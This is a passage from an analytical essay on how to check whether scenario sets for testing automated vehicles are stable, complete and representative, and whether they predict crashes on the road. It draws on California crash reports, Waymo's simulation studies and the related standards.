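Even with one coder and one method, the clusters might depend on which crashes happened to occur. A bootstrap test checks for this by drawing a new sample of 168 crashes from the original 168, with repeats allowed, and clustering it again. Each new sample leaves out about 37% of the crashes and includes others more than once. Repeating this several hundred times shows how often each original cluster reappears.

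A simple measure of this is the number of crashes that the old and new clusters share, divided by the number in either. Suppose a new sample includes six of the eight Left Turn crashes, and the most similar new cluster contains five of them plus three other crashes. The overlap is 5 out of 9, or 0.56, so the new sample only partly reproduces the original cluster.

Song and colleagues didn't run such a test. The Stop cluster would probably stay intact, since 38 of its crashes have the same sequence. The nine crashes in Hit Others have eight different sequences, so that cluster could easily break up.

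### How many future crashes would be new?

A set of crash types might be stable and still miss much of what happens on the road. Coverage is the share of relevant real situations that the set includes. Cluster membership is a poor measure of coverage because k-medoids assigns every crash to its nearest centre, however far away. The share of crashes that fall into one of the seven clusters is therefore always 100%.

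Setting a maximum distance between sequences helps, but the limit can be too strict or too generous. If another driver reverses into a stopped automated vehicle, the sequence is "automated vehicle stops, other vehicle backs up, struck". That is one insertion away from "stops, struck", so the crash would count as covered even under a tight limit. But a test based on "stops, struck" would be wrong, because it would simulate a car approaching at speed instead of one reversing. So the tester also has to specify which events a scenario must contain to represent a crash.

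Counting exact sequences gives a stricter measure. The 168 crashes in the 2021 list have 79 different sequences, of which 55 occur only once. Song and colleagues don't estimate how many future crashes would have a sequence that isn't on the list, but their counts are enough to do so with the Good-Turing formula, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

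P(new) ≈ n₁ / N = 55 / 168 ≈ 33%

Here n₁ is the number of sequences that occur once and N is the number of crashes. We can see why this works by removing one crash from the list and checking whether any of the other 167 has the same sequence. For 55 of the 168 crashes, none does. A sample of this size leaves considerable uncertainty, with an approximate 95% interval of 24% to 42%.

Many of those sequences would differ only slightly from ones already on the list. For example, "decelerates, other vehicle passes on the left, struck" occurs once, but it adds only one event to "decelerates, struck", which occurs four times. If two crashes match when their sequences differ by at most one added or missing event, the number of crashes without a match falls from 55 to 24, or 14% of the sample.

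The list is weakest for crashes in which the automated vehicle hit something. Eight of the ten such crashes have no near match, compared with 16 of the 158 in which another party or an object hit the automated vehicle.

Both estimates assume that future crashes will come from the same mix as past ones, but the mix of clusters changed significantly between 2015 and 2019. Andriola and colleagues also needed new event labels for later crashes, which is further evidence that the mix isn't stable. For a later fleet, 33% is probably too low.

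### Testing the types on later crashes

A better check is to build the types from early crashes and see how well they fit later ones. The California data would allow this, with 95 crashes from 2015 to 2018 and 73 from 2019. The researcher would fix the labels, the distance measure, the cluster centres and the maximum distance before looking at the 2019 reports. Someone who hadn't seen the clusters would then code the later crashes.

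The main result would be the share of 2019 crashes that fall within the limit. Other useful results would be how many crashes needed a new label, how many were close to a centre but lacked an essential event, and whether injury crashes were covered as well as the others. If 80% of the 73 crashes were covered, the 95% interval would be about 71% to 89%. The 555 crashes in the combined data up to 2023 would give a more precise estimate.

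The published 2021 table can't be used for this test because it doesn't give the year of each sequence. The study shows how the seven clusters were distributed in each year, but it formed those clusters from all five years of data. That data included the 2019 crashes, so their fit to the clusters doesn't count as a prediction.

Splitting the data by company would show whether scenario types built from one company's crashes also work for another's. A researcher could build the types from Cruise's crashes and test them on Waymo's, then do the reverse. If the types worked for the same company's later crashes but not for the other company's, a tester would have good reason not to apply them to a third company's vehicles.

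### What crash reports leave out

Representativeness is about whether the scenarios have realistic frequencies and values, and a set can cover every type and still do badly on this. The share of a crash type in the reports depends on how often it happens and how likely it is to be reported:

share in reports ∝ share on the road × chance of being reported

Suppose 60 of a fleet's 100 crashes are minor hits from behind. If the company has to report only 20 of those 60 but all of the other 40, minor hits from behind make up 60% of the crashes but only 33% of the reports. A tester who chose scenarios in proportion to the reports would run about half as many of these tests as the full crash record would justify. The current damage thresholds for reporting could have this effect, although its size is unknown.

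The crash reports leave out near misses. If an automated vehicle hesitates in a junction 1,000 times and another car hits it once, the reports contain only that one crash. Records of the other 999 occasions would help testers see what made the difference. The reports also leave out cases where a safety driver prevented a crash, which may include the automated system's most serious errors.

A more awkward problem is that the companies write the crash reports themselves. Andriola and colleagues say they tried to reduce the bias in these narratives by giving similar descriptions the same label. This helps when two companies use different words for the same action, but it can't restore an action that a company left out. If a company reports that a vehicle was stopped but omits that it had just set off and stopped again, the hesitation is recorded as an ordinary stop. Companies have some incentive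 to write it that way, so hesitation may be more common than the sequences suggest. Sensor recordings from even a modest random sample of crashes would show how often companies leave out such actions.

Andriola and colleagues kept only Waymo and Cruise, which makes the sequences easier to compare, but the results describe the streets, software and operating policies of just two companies.

### Reweighting

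Researchers can correct some of these distortions by giving each crash a weight. In the example of light knocks, counting each reported knock three times would bring their share back to 60%. But researchers would need to know that only one in three is reported, and they can't learn this from the reports alone. Older California reports could help because they covered crashes with any amount of damage, though only those involving test vehicles.

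Weights can also adapt a sample to a new area. Suppose a company plans a service with 30% of its miles in a dense city centre and 70% in suburbs. Using the 2021 crash rates, with Cruise as a guide to the city centre (67 crashes per million miles) and Waymo as a guide to the suburbs (15), the expected number of crashes per million miles is

0.3 × 67 + 0.7 × 15 = 20.1 + 10.5 = 30.6

About 66% of the expected crashes would be in the city centre, while Cruise accounts for 60% of the two companies' crashes in the sample, so each Cruise crash would get a weight of about 1.1 and each Waymo crash about 0.9. But this assumes that the companies differ only because of their streets. If Cruise's software was also worse, the forecast would include Cruise's faults, which the company being forecast may not share.

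Large weights make the results less reliable. Suppose a tester decided that crashes like the nine in Hit Others should make up half of the set. The effective sample size is

n<sub>eff</sub> = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which in this case is about 34. In other words, the 168 weighted crashes would give roughly as much information as 34 unweighted ones. Weights also can't help with a type of crash that nobody recorded, because any multiple of zero is still zero.

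A tester who wants to find faults might have good reason not to use a representative set, since it makes little sense to use a third of the tests on minor collisions at red lights. The tester can run more of the rare and severe scenarios, as long as they record each scenario's real frequency and don't treat the overall failure rate as an estimate of the crash rate.

### Measuring coverage without crashes

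Developers also measure how much of the operational design domain a scenario database covers. The simplest way is to list the relevant conditions and check which of them appear. Five types of road, three kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather and four kinds of traffic control make 240 combinations, and more variables would soon make the number unmanageable. A common compromise is to cover every pair of conditions, such as rain with darkness or a roundabout with snow. This example has only 95 pairs, and each scenario covers six of them, so a few dozen scenarios could be enough. But pairwise coverage can miss a crash that happens only when three conditions coincide.

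Another approach calculates how much recorded driving belongs to at least one scenario in the database. If the scenarios account for 90 of 100 recorded hours, the coverage is 90%, and an engineer can examine the other ten hours for situations that the database lacks. The result depends on how broadly the scenarios are defined. A scenario called "vehicle drives along a road" would cover nearly all the recorded hours, but it would be too broad to test much.

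Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, avoid recorded traffic altogether. They define a space of possible scenarios, in which each point is a starting situation plus everything the other vehicles do at each time step. Their measure is the share of that space that is dangerous for the tested vehicle:

dangerous share = volume of dangerous scenarios / volume of all scenarios

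A scenario counts as dangerous if the time to collision falls to a chosen threshold at any moment. In most cases, the researchers estimate the share of dangerous scenarios by simulating randomly drawn ones. When the tested vehicle follows another car using a simple linear rule, the safe scenarios form a convex shape, so the researchers can calculate its volume exactly.

To keep the space small, the model includes at most three lanes and the six nearest vehicles. A scenario ends when the tested vehicle changes lanes or a different set of vehicles surrounds it, which could split some crash sequences in two. For example, a car might cut in front of the automated vehicle, which then brakes and is hit from behind by a third vehicle. The cut-in would usually end one scenario, and the braking would belong to the next. The model also ignores a vehicle's position within its lane, so it couldn't properly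 represent two vehicles scraping past each other on a narrow street.

The share of the space that is dangerous depends on the limits of the space. One example is a single moment in which one car follows another, with gaps from 5 to 100 metres, speeds from 0 to 40 m/s, and a threshold of one second. If the cars' length is ignored, 4.7% of the combinations are dangerous. Raising the maximum gap to 200 metres lowers this to 2.3%, even though nothing has become safer. Two vehicles can therefore be compared only within the same limits. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the share is not a crash rate.

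They also argue that for highly automated vehicles, this measure ranks vehicles in approximately the same order as their crash rates would. They present this as a theorem, but it depends on assuming that the scenarios in which only one of the two vehicles fails are about equally likely on the road. Suppose vehicle A fails in 2% of the space and vehicle B fails in a different 1%, but the situations where B fails occur ten times as often. B looks twice as safe by volume but would have five times as many failures on the road.

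The method rates a vehicle, so it doesn't show whether a set of crash-based scenarios is complete. But a tester could use it to find gaps in the set by looking for dangerous regions that no scenario comes close to.

### What rules and standards ask for

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on hazards that arise without any component failing, addresses completeness by dividing scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and give evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. That evidence could include an estimate of how many future crashes would fit none of the existing scenario types, or a test of those types on later crashes.

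The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles list a minimum set of traffic scenarios and set out principles for deriving others from the vehicle's operational design domain. The scenarios must cover normal driving, critical situations and system failures. Crash sequences can contribute mainly to the critical situations, since the 2021 sample contains no system faults.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Its guidance on critical scenarios describes another vehicle cutting in, the vehicle ahead leaving the lane and revealing an obstacle, and the vehicle ahead braking. In all three, the danger is in front of the tested vehicle, whereas in the most common type of crash in the California reports, it comes from behind.

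## Checking that test results predict safety on the road

A scenario set could pass every check of its coding and coverage and still produce results that have little to do with crashes on the road. In their 2022 paper on intersection crashes, Song and colleagues proposed validating scenarios by running each one in a simulator, with an automated driving system controlling one of the vehicles. A scenario counts as useful for finding flaws if the system fails to stay safe. They suggested repeating this with systems from several developers, but left the validation itself for future work.

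A failure shows that the scenario can expose a weakness, as long as the simulation is realistic and a better driver could have avoided the crash. Suppose a car pulls out 8 metres in front of a vehicle travelling at 13 m/s. Even if the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay, it needs 10.6 metres to stop. Unless the vehicle can swerve, every system will fail, so the scenario will always count as useful. If the car pulls out 60 metres ahead, any competent system will stop in time, and the scenario will look useless until someone tests a poor system.

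The proposal also ignores how often a situation arises, so it can't show whether a flaw matters on the road. If a conflict is a situation in which someone has to act to avoid a crash, then

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that end in a crash

A system that fails half the time in a conflict that arises once every 100 million miles has 0.005 extra crashes per million miles. One that fails 1% of the time in a conflict that arises once every 10,000 miles has one extra crash per million miles, or 200 times as many.

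Passing is also weak evidence of safety. If a system passes 300 random variations of the second conflict, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is still about 1% (3/300). At that rate, this conflict alone could cause a crash every million miles.

### Does the simulation reproduce real crashes?

One check is to simulate events whose outcomes are known. The tester sets aside some recorded crashes, builds the simulated drivers from the rest, then simulates the crashes that were set aside and compares them with the recordings on impact speed, braking and timing. The comparison should include near misses, because a simulator in which everyone drives badly would reproduce the crashes but also turn near misses into crashes.

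It is doubtful whether scenarios built from written reports would pass this check. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) says it is unclear whether such simulations are realistic enough to support a safety claim. Its system avoids simulation and instead searches the reports for crashes similar to the current driving situation, then gives them to a language-and-vision model that monitors safety.

Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, tested whether recordings of normal driving and near-crashes could replace crash data. They used drone videos of German motorways, which contained 110,000 vehicle trajectories, each typically 420 metres long, and data from SHRP2, the American study that CrashSim also draws on. To turn these events into rear-end crashes, they assumed the driver behind was asleep and never braked. They then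 compared the results with motorway crashes that German investigators had reconstructed in depth.

The artificial crashes had substantially different impact speeds from the real ones, whether or not the car behind had automatic emergency braking. They also included far fewer cases of a car catching up with a much slower one at high speed. Short recordings of normal traffic would rarely capture such an approach. The drone videos cover about 46,000 vehicle-kilometres, which would include about 0.13 crashes at the American average of 4.4 crashes per million miles.

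The crashes generated from near-crashes did match the real ones in time to collision before impact. A generator can therefore look realistic on one measure but not another, and a tester who cares about injuries needs accurate impact speeds. Olleja and colleagues conclude that using near-crashes requires great care and that small amounts of everyday driving data are not much use for this purpose. Only 46 real crashes matched the sleeping-driver assumption, and only seven of those had reconstructed motion before the impact.

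*Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) offers a synthetic set of rear-end crashes as a benchmark for other generators. This would help when there are too few real crashes for a direct comparison, but any error in the benchmark would make a generator with the same error look accurate.

Simulated drivers need checking too. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) examined a published driver model using 3,279 lane changes by real drivers on busy motorways. The study fitted the model to each lane change, then ran the model in the same situation. The model crashed or drove off the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. If a model this poor controlled the car behind an automated vehicle, a tester could easily blame the automated vehicle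 for crashes that the model caused.

Before each new driverless service, Waymo checks its simulator by running about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a test track with the same software, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). Soft dummies stand in for pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and the simulated vehicle is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs.

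These criteria are one-sided, so a simulator in which the vehicle always braked too late would pass. That is acceptable if the aim is to avoid approving an unsafe system, but not if it is to forecast a crash rate. Tests with the dummies also can't show whether a simulated driver behind the vehicle reacts like a real one, which matters most for vehicles struck while stopped.

### The driver used as the standard

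In some scenarios nobody could avoid a crash, so testers often compare the automated system with a reference driver model, which simulates a human driver in the same situation. Waymo's model is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists, because everyone looks away sometimes.

NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent. A car that suddenly swerves into the lane produces a faster response than one that drifts over gradually. Waymo fitted a straight line to this relationship, using recordings of drivers who had their eyes on the road. The company then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the response with the best outcome. This makes the standard stricter, since a real driver has to choose without knowing how each would turn out.

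The company can also make the standard easier or harder by changing how quickly the comparison driver responds. It uses faster responses in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles, because hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is more likely to cause serious injury. The response time can determine whether an automated vehicle passes. In the left-turn example, a driver who braked after 1.5 seconds stopped in time, while one who braked after 2.5 seconds hit the turning car. An automated vehicle that also hit the car would fail when compared with the first driver but might match the second.

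UN Regulation 157 also uses reference drivers; its Annex 3 describes two models as benchmarks for approving automated systems. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) examines how competent and careful these models are. In a licentiate thesis, Olleja concludes that authorities must validate such models on a range of data before using them in regulations.

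In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model it describes as more realistic. Like NIEON, ReD represents driving as an attempt to minimize surprise. Changing the reference driver changes the pass mark, so anyone comparing older and newer software would have to score both against the same model.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, tested Waymo's system in simulations of real crashes between human drivers and other road users. They identified 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and could use 72 of them. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results or why.

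The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations. In 52, the software replaced the initiator, the road user whose unexpected action started the conflict. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react.

Waymo's software obeys speed limits, so it would often have reached the crash site at a different time from the original driver. The researchers shifted the Waymo vehicle's starting point so that it and the other road user would still collide if neither reacted. The other road user followed a fixed path and never tried to avoid the crash. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

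| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The initiator half of the test probably couldn't distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. Many of the original drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned across traffic without a large enough gap, and software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane would avoid a good many of these crashes. The result does show that Waymo's software didn't make these mistakes.

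The responder cases are more demanding. Waymo's software avoided 20 of these crashes without urgent braking or steering and another 12 with an urgent manoeuvre. Four others were less severe but not avoided. In these, another road user turned left across the Waymo vehicle's path too late for it to stop, and its impact speed was 19% to 66% lower than the original driver's.

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was waiting at a red light in one, had just started moving after the light turned green in another, and was driving at a constant speed in the third. Scanlon and colleagues say that such cases offer little or no chance to avoid the crash. That claim is fair for these three, but the simulated driver behind couldn't have responded to anything the Waymo did differently.

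Waymo's public summary, *Replaying real life* (2021), was more flattering. It reports that the software avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes "aside from the crashes in which it was struck from behind". That exception is large because other drivers often hit Waymo's vehicles from behind.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a later study, adds NIEON, the reference driver, to the comparison. It covers 16 conflicts, the same as the number of Chandler responder cases that Waymo's software either avoided with an urgent manoeuvre or made less severe. Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. NIEON made five of the crashes less severe and failed to improve one, so it presumably avoided the other ten.

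If these are the same 16 cases, Waymo's software avoided 12, only two more than NIEON, the reference driver. Scanlon and colleagues report that the software had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every simulated event, but this can't be true of any case that both avoided. The test seems to separate the two drivers, but this is based on very few crashes.

Each of the 72 crashes also has only one reconstruction, although police evidence rarely shows exact speeds and positions. In *A method for predicting crash configurations using counterfactual simulations and real-world data*, Leledakis, Lindman and colleagues (2021) deal with this uncertainty by varying the details of each case. Starting from investigations of crashes involving Volvo cars in Sweden, they prepared 1,010 motorway rear-end crashes and 4,814 urban crashes between vehicles on crossing paths, then simulated which would remain if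 the cars had automatic emergency braking. Waymo's results would be much more convincing if they held up across a similar range of variations.

### Thirteen thousand scenarios

The Chandler study covers a small number of severe crashes in one suburb. Waymo's main scenario test, Collision Avoidance Testing, is much broader. For the driverless services in San Francisco and Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues used more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something surprising. The scenarios come from human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own driving, and engineers' knowledge of the system. About 48% involve a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist, and the rest involve vehicles.

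Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, its software must do at least as well as NIEON in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number of events likely to cause serious injury. This prevents good results with turning cars from hiding bad results with pedestrians. The software Waymo tested for San Francisco and Phoenix passed.

Before judging its own software, Waymo checks its test scenarios by running slower and faster versions of the reference driver through them. If the versions' results don't differ by a statistically significant amount in a group of scenarios, the company adds more scenarios to that group.

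A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose the standard reference driver crashes in 20% of a group's scenarios and a slower one crashes in 30%. If the group has 20 scenarios, the difference is well within chance:

z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.20 × 0.80 / 20) ≈ 1.1

At the usual threshold of 1.96, the group needs at least 62 scenarios. Waymo's groups contain about 370 on average, though some are presumably much smaller. The check shows that the scenarios can detect slow reactions, but not whether they can detect a system that reacts quickly and chooses the wrong manoeuvre.

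Kusano and colleagues also argue that the set of test scenarios converges on a representative sample of the conflicts a vehicle will meet, because Waymo keeps adding situations from the road. As evidence, they reviewed 419 events in which a safety driver took over and a simulation predicted a collision if the driver had not. The existing scenarios covered 313 events. The other 106 (25%) were new, and nearly half of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways.

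This supports the claim that feedback from the road is useful, but it is a single measurement, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 30%. To demonstrate convergence, Waymo would need to publish the same figure for later batches of events from the same streets and show it falling, while keeping the definition of "covered" fixed. A looser definition would lower the figure even if no scenarios were added.

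The method largely leaves out the most common crash in the public record. It doesn't count collisions in which only the rear of the automated vehicle is hit, or any that happen while the vehicle is stationary. Kusano and colleagues exclude these because they say the software and the reference driver would have the same outcome. That is true if the vehicle is already waiting at a red light, but may not be if the software brakes harder than the reference driver would have, since the braking can determine whether the car behind stops in time.

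Tests built from the seconds before a crash also leave out later collisions caused by the automated vehicle's response, such as when it stops for a cyclist and a driver who was not part of the original conflict runs into it. Estimating that risk would require predicting what other people do. So the software could do well on these tests while causing more rear-end crashes.

One of Waymo's examples suggests that a worse score doesn't always mean worse driving. In a group of simulated scenarios with crossing pedestrians, a new software release had more collisions than the previous one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and, since the software still met the standard, made no further changes. The company may well have been right, but the example doesn't establish whether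 the collision count or the engineers' judgement was the better guide to safety on the road.

In all of these studies, Waymo tested its own system. The company wrote the driving software, built the simulator, chose the scenarios and set the pass mark. Publishing the method in this much detail is valuable, and hiring an outside firm for the Chandler reconstructions removed one source of bias. But outsiders can't repeat the tests without access to Waymo's software.

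### Planted faults

Another way to check a scenario set is to add faults to copies of a driving system on purpose. An engineer could delay a copy's braking by half a second, make it miss one stationary object in twenty, or make it brake for shadows. A tester who doesn't know which copies are faulty then runs the scenarios and tries to identify the faulty ones. The test should also include unmodified copies, because otherwise a tester who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

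Even a fairly large experiment of this kind would leave some uncertainty. If the scenarios revealed 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be about 68% to 99%. That estimate would apply only to the kinds of fault the engineer thought to plant.

Galloway (2023), in *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, did something similar with real sensor errors. Galloway used federal crash data to choose common intersection scenarios, ran them on a closed road with an automated Lincoln, and measured the errors by comparing where the car's sensors placed the other vehicle with where it actually was. Galloway then simulated crashes and evasive manoeuvres twice, once with perfect detection and once with the measured errors.

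The errors changed the estimated risk of injury by an amount that depended on the type of crash and the manoeuvre. They did this mainly by changing the direction of the collision force. A test that recorded only whether the vehicles touched could therefore have missed much of the effect.

Recalls, such as those by Cruise and Zoox for unexpected braking, provide real faults for checking a set of test scenarios. If the companies made the software from before and after a recall available, an independent tester could check whether the old version fails the scenarios and the new one passes. Waymo's method would probably miss unnecessary braking, because every scenario contains a real conflict.

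A large difference in scores doesn't show that a test predicts safety on the road unless there is independent evidence about which system is better. Peng and colleagues found large differences between driving programs using CrashSim. They tested the programs only in simulation, so nobody knows whether the lowest-scoring program would also crash most on the road.

### Comparing scores with later crashes

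Predictive validity is the degree to which results on a scenario set forecast crashes on the road. To measure it, a researcher would record scores for several systems or software versions before they drive on public roads, then compare the scores with their crash rates. The scores and crash rates should cover the same type of crash, because a score for avoiding pedestrians may not help predict how often other drivers hit the vehicle from behind.

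For the Stop cluster, the score could be the share of simulated followers that hit the vehicle. If a new version halves that share, the crash rate on the road should fall, provided the vehicle enters such situations as often as before.

The 2021 study found 57 Stop crashes in about 6.0 million miles, or 9.5 per million. Suppose the new version really does halve this rate. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level can use the approximation

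(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = (ln 2)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the expected numbers of crashes for the old and new versions. If both drive the same distance, n₂ is half of n₁, and the equation gives about 49 crashes against 25. At 9.5 crashes per million miles, each version has to drive about 5.2 million miles.

Smaller improvements and rarer crashes need much more driving:

| Type of crash | Original rate per million miles | Reduction to detect | Miles needed per version |
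|---|---|---|---|
| Stop cluster | 9.5 | 50% | 5.2 million |
| Stop cluster | 9.5 | 20% | 37 million |
| Hesitation cluster | 2.2 | 50% | 23 million |
| Left Turn cluster | 1.3 | 50% | 37 million |
| Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes, up to March 2026 | 0.33 | 50% | 148 million |

The last row means that comparing two versions would take about 300 million miles, more than all the driverless miles covered by Waymo's published figures. Light collisions are more practical to study, but current reporting rules leave out many of them.

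For a large fleet, 5.2 million miles is manageable. Waymo averaged nearly 1.9 million miles a month from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, so it would need about three months to drive that far with each software version. If the company updated its software more often, it would have to combine the miles from similar versions.

One correct prediction would be weak evidence, because a test score unrelated to road safety would still predict the direction of a change in the crash rate half the time. Five correct predictions out of five would be more persuasive, since chance alone would produce them only about 3% of the time. If each prediction compared a separate pair of versions, five predictions would require ten versions and about 52 million miles of driving, even if the crash rates in every pair differed by a factor of two.

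Comparing companies instead would avoid the wait for new software, but a test score unrelated to safety would still put three companies in the right order one time in six by chance. The companies also drive on different streets, which makes the comparison less fair. It would be fairer for one company to run the old and new software at the same time in the same service area, assigning vehicles to each version at random.

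Counting near misses could reduce the mileage needed. If drivers had to brake hard behind the automated vehicle 20 times for every collision, about 260,000 miles per version would produce enough of these events to detect a halving in their rate. But the researcher would first have to show that fewer near misses mean fewer crashes. Olleja and colleagues cite research linking increases in near misses to increases in crashes, and note that the link is harder to see in normal driving. California's new hard-braking reports would help only a little, because they record braking by the test vehicle, not by the car behind it.

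Neither Song and colleagues nor Kusano and colleagues compared scenario results with later crashes. Kusano and colleagues say their method does not aim to estimate a crash rate, and their scenarios are not weighted by how often each situation occurs.

Published results allow a rough comparison between simulation and the road. In the Chandler simulations, Waymo's software avoided 17 of 21 intersection crashes as the responder and reduced the severity of the other four, but it made no difference when another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo's later injury figures follow the same pattern. They show a 96% reduction in intersection crashes and perhaps little or no reduction in other drivers running into its vehicles. This is encouraging, but the software changed between the simulations and the later figures, and an engineer could have predicted the same pattern without a simulation.

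Waymo probably has most of the data for a proper study, since Waymo (2022) says it uses Collision Avoidance Testing to evaluate new software for its driverless fleet. An outside researcher would need:

- the scenario results for each version, by type of crash;
- the miles and stationary hours that each version drove, by type of road;
- every contact, however light, with the software version and a recording of the preceding seconds.

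The researcher would also need some scenarios that the developer had never seen. Engineers who keep fixing failures on the same 13,000 scenarios can raise the score without improving safety as much in other situations. Scanlon and colleagues warn that a developer relying only on the Chandler crashes could fit its system too closely to them.
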